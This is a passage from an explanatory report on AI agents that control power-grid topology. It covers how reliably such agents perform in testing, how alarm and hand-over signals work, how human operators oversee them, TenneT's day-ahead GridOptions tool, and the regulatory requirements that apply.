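which gives p ≈ 3/5,600, or 0.054%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore can't rule out one failure every 1,870 days, or about every five years. With a single lost day in the test, the figure would have been about three years. To rule out more than one failure per century at the same confidence, an agent would have to complete about 300 simulated years without a failure, nearly 20 times as many days as this test had.

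Testing five copies of a network on the same 5,600 days doesn't give 28,000 independent days, because all five copies face the same weather and demand. The 5,600 days are not fully independent either, since they come from about 200 scenarios of 28 days each. If the agent always completed either every day of a scenario or none, the test would amount to only 200 trials, and the same calculation would allow a failure rate of 1.5%, or one lost day in 67. The real dependence is surely weaker than that, but the true limit may still be well short of five years.

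Repeating the scenarios with new random outages would test the agent against more outages but not against more weather. If the scenarios contain no long, cold spell without wind, repeating them will not show how the agent copes with one. Also, when researchers test several agents and single out the one with no failures, part of its success may be luck.

The five-year figure is also for a grid in which no line ever fails. With two random outages a day, the same hybrids lost about one day in twenty.

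### How the test grids differ from a real one

Both standard grids run on synthetic scenarios. The 118-bus version in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* uses a hypothetical 2050 generation mix with less than 3% fossil fuel. The simulator also gives agents the exact state of the grid, whereas control room operators work from measurements that can be wrong or missing.

In some respects the test grids are harder to operate than a real one. Lehna and colleagues attribute the unavoidable failures after the loss of one line to a design error, because Grid2Op doesn't let agents reduce demand. A real operator could disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied.

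Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe requirements that academic work often leaves out. TenneT's operators need security checks to cover busbar failures as well as line failures. They want few switching actions, and they need to know which switches nobody can operate remotely. They also expect to see loadings from the same simulator they use in daily operation.

In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected such requirements by showing operators proposed topologies and asking whether they would switch to each one and, if not, why not. The answers became constraints for the search program. An agent trained on either test grid has learned none of these constraints unless the experimenters added them.

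A company could run an agent silently on real data from its control room, with no power to act. The trial would reveal missing measurements and proposed switching actions that cannot be carried out. But the operators' actions would determine the agent's next inputs, so this would not be a closed-loop test and could only supplement the simulations, not replace them.

### Recognising when not to act

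The easiest signal to use is the model's own output. In the earlier five-object example, the outputs were almost as close to a switch that badly overloaded line C as to the one that relieved it. An agent could hand over to an operator whenever the output is almost equally close to two actions.

That rule would also hand over many harmless choices, because a model is just as unsure when three actions are equally good. More seriously, an output near 1 means only that the expert usually moved this object in the training examples that the model treats as similar, not that the move is safe. When an unfamiliar line is out, the fully connected network's accuracy drops to about a third, but it wasn't trained to be less confident in such cases.

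Measured accuracy can be a better guide than the network's outputs to when an agent should act alone. If an agent acted only in the default topology, where the network is most accurate, its rate of disagreement with the expert would fall from 23.4% to 5.5%, but it would hand over 54% of its decisions, or about one a day on this small grid. The remaining errors would occur in the most familiar situations.

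Disagreement between models is a second sign that an action may be wrong. Five copies of a network that each have a 23.4% chance of error would all be wrong only 0.07% of the time if they erred independently, but 23.4% of the time if they always made the same errors. In the latter case, disagreement would never reveal an error. Copies trained on the same recordings fall somewhere in between.

The agent can also check whether a situation resembles its training data. A simple rule that needs no statistics is that the agent doesn't act if a line is out that was never out in the training data. This would catch exactly the outages on which the fully connected network performs so badly. More general methods measure the distance to the nearest recorded situation, but the result depends on how distance is defined. For example, moving one line to the other busbar at first changes only one of the network's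 344 inputs, although it can redirect hundreds of amperes.

A familiar situation doesn't guarantee a correct action either. In the nearest-neighbour test described earlier, accuracy was only 44% when the expert's action differed in the most similar situation, and such cases were not necessarily unusual by this measure. None of the three signals can replace the simulation check, which at least calculates what the action would do.

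### Alarms before a failure

An agent that detects that it may fail still has to warn someone in time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that included this task. Agents operated a 36-substation section of the 118-bus grid in 24 one-week scenarios while an opponent disabled lines about once a day. An agent could raise an alarm for one of three regions if it had low confidence that its actions would work.

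The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a failure, which the organisers considered enough time for an operator to study the problem. Alarms less than ten minutes or more than an hour ahead earned nothing. An agent earned 100 points for completing a scenario and lost 200 for a failure without a valid alarm. It could also earn 100 for a well-timed alarm before a failure, but only about two thirds of that if the alarm named the wrong region. Alarms made up 30% of the total score.

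The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four of its eight. The winner also raised an alarm before its other three failures, but only ten minutes ahead. Often, the failure came so soon after the opponent disabled an important line that an earlier warning wasn't possible.

The agents were also poor at locating the trouble. The published scores imply that eight of the nine valid alarms were for the wrong region. This assumes that the penalty for bad timing grew with the square of the error, which fits all nine scores, while the linear formula printed in the paper does not.

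The winner raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, in which there were eight failures. The other alarms were not all mistakes, since the agent may have then solved the problem itself, but an operator would have had to look into each one.

Marot and colleagues then tried two simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios. The first raised an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of the lines the opponent could attack. They paired each rule with two agents, one that did nothing and an expert program that simulated its actions. Neither agent completed any scenario.

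| Failures with a valid alarm, out of 24 | Overload rule | Rule with simulated line losses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | 14 | 21 |
| Expert program | 10 | 13 |

The more capable agent was harder to supervise. If an agent never acts, an overload during an outage nearly always leads to failure. A capable agent resolves many overloads, so a useful alarm has to predict which ones it won't. The simple rules couldn't do this and used up the attention budget on problems the expert program could handle.

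A trained predictor might do better. Lehna and colleagues built one from 189,563 snapshots of the 118-bus grid. Half came from heavily loaded moments that the grid survived, and the rest from 5, 15 or 25 minutes before a failure. The best of their five models, mentioned earlier, had 87% accuracy and did equally well on a separate validation set of scenarios. It was less accurate at predicting how soon a failure would come, with 82% overall accuracy across the four categories.

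The 87% would mean far less in a control room, where failures are rare. If one in every 1,000 heavily loaded moments leads to a failure, and the model is right 87% of the time both when a failure follows and when none does, then out of 100,000 such moments it would predict 87 of the 100 failures and raise 12,987 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 150 would be genuine. A higher alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures.

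Lehna and colleagues suggest that a warning 25 minutes before a failure would let the agent alert an operator in time. That is ten minutes less than the target in the alarm competition, and failures were also hardest for their model to recognise at that point. Sixteen of the model's 30 most informative inputs recorded how long a particular line had been overloaded. The type of agent running the grid was also among the 30, so a predictor trained on one agent's failures may not work for another's.

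### The operator as the last check

Once a line is overloaded in the simulator, an operator has very little time to review a suggestion. In the toy cascade described earlier, the overload appears at 08:05 and the last useful correction is at 08:10. An operator who first hears of the problem at 08:05 has time to approve or reject a suggestion, but not to carry out the kind of study for which the competition allowed 35 minutes. Real lines may tolerate an overload for longer or shorter than simulated ones, so a company would need to work out how long its own lines can tolerate one.

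Fast advice helps a little. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, a 2022 paper, describes a demonstration in which an assistant suggests several topology actions, with an N-1 security check for each, and the operator chooses one. The assistant needs less than a second, which leaves the operator nearly all the available time to evaluate the options. According to the paper, operators of real grids anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance.

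Reviewing good suggestions day after day is difficult. The winner of the alarm competition took 23.5 actions a week. If operators had to approve every action and one in 100 were dangerous, a dangerous suggestion would appear about once a month. If five operators shared the shifts equally, each would see one about every five months, after approving roughly a hundred good ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, is a serious risk under such conditions. Marot and colleagues also warn of the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators who rarely intervene no longer know what is happening when they suddenly have to.

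The operator may also lack an independent way to judge the suggestion. If the agent simulates its actions first, any dangerous action that reaches the operator will have looked safe in the simulation. An operator who repeats the calculation with the same line limits and breaker positions will get the same result. A useful review therefore draws on information the agent doesn't have, such as what a neighbouring grid reports by phone or the knowledge that a breaker is faulty.

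Few published control-room experiments seem to measure how often operators accept a wrong topology suggestion. The alarm competition had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether an operator would have used the 35 minutes well. The interviews by Westerbeck and colleagues show that operators reject proposals and can explain why, but those operators had been asked to look for objections, which is different from working a busy night shift.

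### GridOptions, a tool that advises a day ahead

TenneT's GridOptions avoids much of the time pressure by giving its advice the evening before. The first version covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations (de Jong and colleagues count eight). It is a search program, not a clone, and works in stages:

1. Calculate approximate flows for all permitted topologies at every time step of the next day, with and without the loss of a grid element.
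2. Keep topologies that stay within the limits for long periods.
3. Combine these into daily schedules that make different compromises between low line loading and little switching.
4. Select 20 to 30 schedules that differ from one another.
5. Recalculate their flows with the simulator used in daily operation and show the results to the operators, who choose.

The program considers only topologies with at most three substations split and at least two lines or transformers on each busbar. In one example from Viebahn and colleagues, switching two substations in the morning removed the predicted overloads at all but one time step.

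The developers found that new schedules every day could overwhelm the operators, who have to understand a schedule thoroughly before they use it. The full calculation could also take too long. The first deployed version therefore tests a fixed shortlist of schedules against each day's forecast. The developers update the shortlist less often, for example once a month, after discussing new schedules with the operators. This gives operators weeks instead of minutes to judge a schedule, but an unusual day may need a remedy that isn't on the list.

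A clone could take over the slow search in this process and propose candidates for the list. This is a much safer first role for an imitation agent than acting alone, because a wrong prediction would do little harm when the full flow calculation and the operators' discussion both come before any switching.

Researchers could also measure how good such proposals are. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses operational data from TenneT to find all the best compromises between objectives for a full day, within a permitted set of topologies and a simplified model of N-1 security. Its results could serve as a benchmark for a clone's advice. Comparing that advice with current practice would be just as informative. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that operators at both grid companies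 it studied still find topologies by hand, from experience.

### A simulation in which only some operators use AI

Some companies may adopt agents before others. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) modelled such a transition in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The "operators" in their simulation are power producers and load aggregators (companies that manage the demand of many customers), not control rooms. Each operator repeatedly chooses how much to produce or consume, and the researchers measured the combined benefit to all of them.

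They gave some of these operators one AI capability at a time and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting. Deciding faster, losing contact less often and choosing the best option more reliably did no clear harm. The fourth capability let operators consider every possible option, while those without AI considered only options close to their current choice. The combined benefit rose steadily with a few AI users, but with many, more runs drifted to a much worse state and stayed there.

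Tapia and colleagues attribute the drift to occasional bad choices, which every operator in the model makes. Operators with AI can choose from the full range of options, so a bad choice can be a very large change that the next operator may be unable to compensate for. Operators without AI make only small changes, so their mistakes are easier to correct. When the researchers restricted the AI users to nearby options too, the drift disappeared.

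RAND's article for general readers gives a somewhat different explanation, in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The model includes no such confusion, and no overloaded lines or cascades. The researchers also couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built it on. They recommend human oversight or keeping AI out of critical positions, but their simulation didn't test oversight.

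For topology control, the study at most supports limiting how much an agent can change at once. A company could, for example, restrict an imitation agent to a short list of actions or to one substation at a time, with a limit on how many substations it may leave split.

### What the rules require

In North America, the binding reliability standards come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standard on operator credentials requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with certified people, so an agent may assist these operators but can't replace them. NERC also published a white paper on artificial intelligence in real-time operations in 2024, but it isn't binding.

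The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. A safety component has a safety function, or its failure endangers people or property. An agent that switches substations on its own to prevent overloads probably meets this definition. A tool that only suggests cheaper schedules for the next day may not, especially if a separate system checks security. The Act also exempts some systems in its high-risk categories that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment.

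The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For uses that the Act lists by purpose, including electricity supply, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

The Act requires such a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to override its output. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and a log of vetoed actions would be a natural part of that record.

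The people in charge must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. A stop button alone doesn't achieve this when a line is overloaded, because the overload remains after the agent stops. An operator or a rule-based expert has to be ready to take over before the line disconnects.
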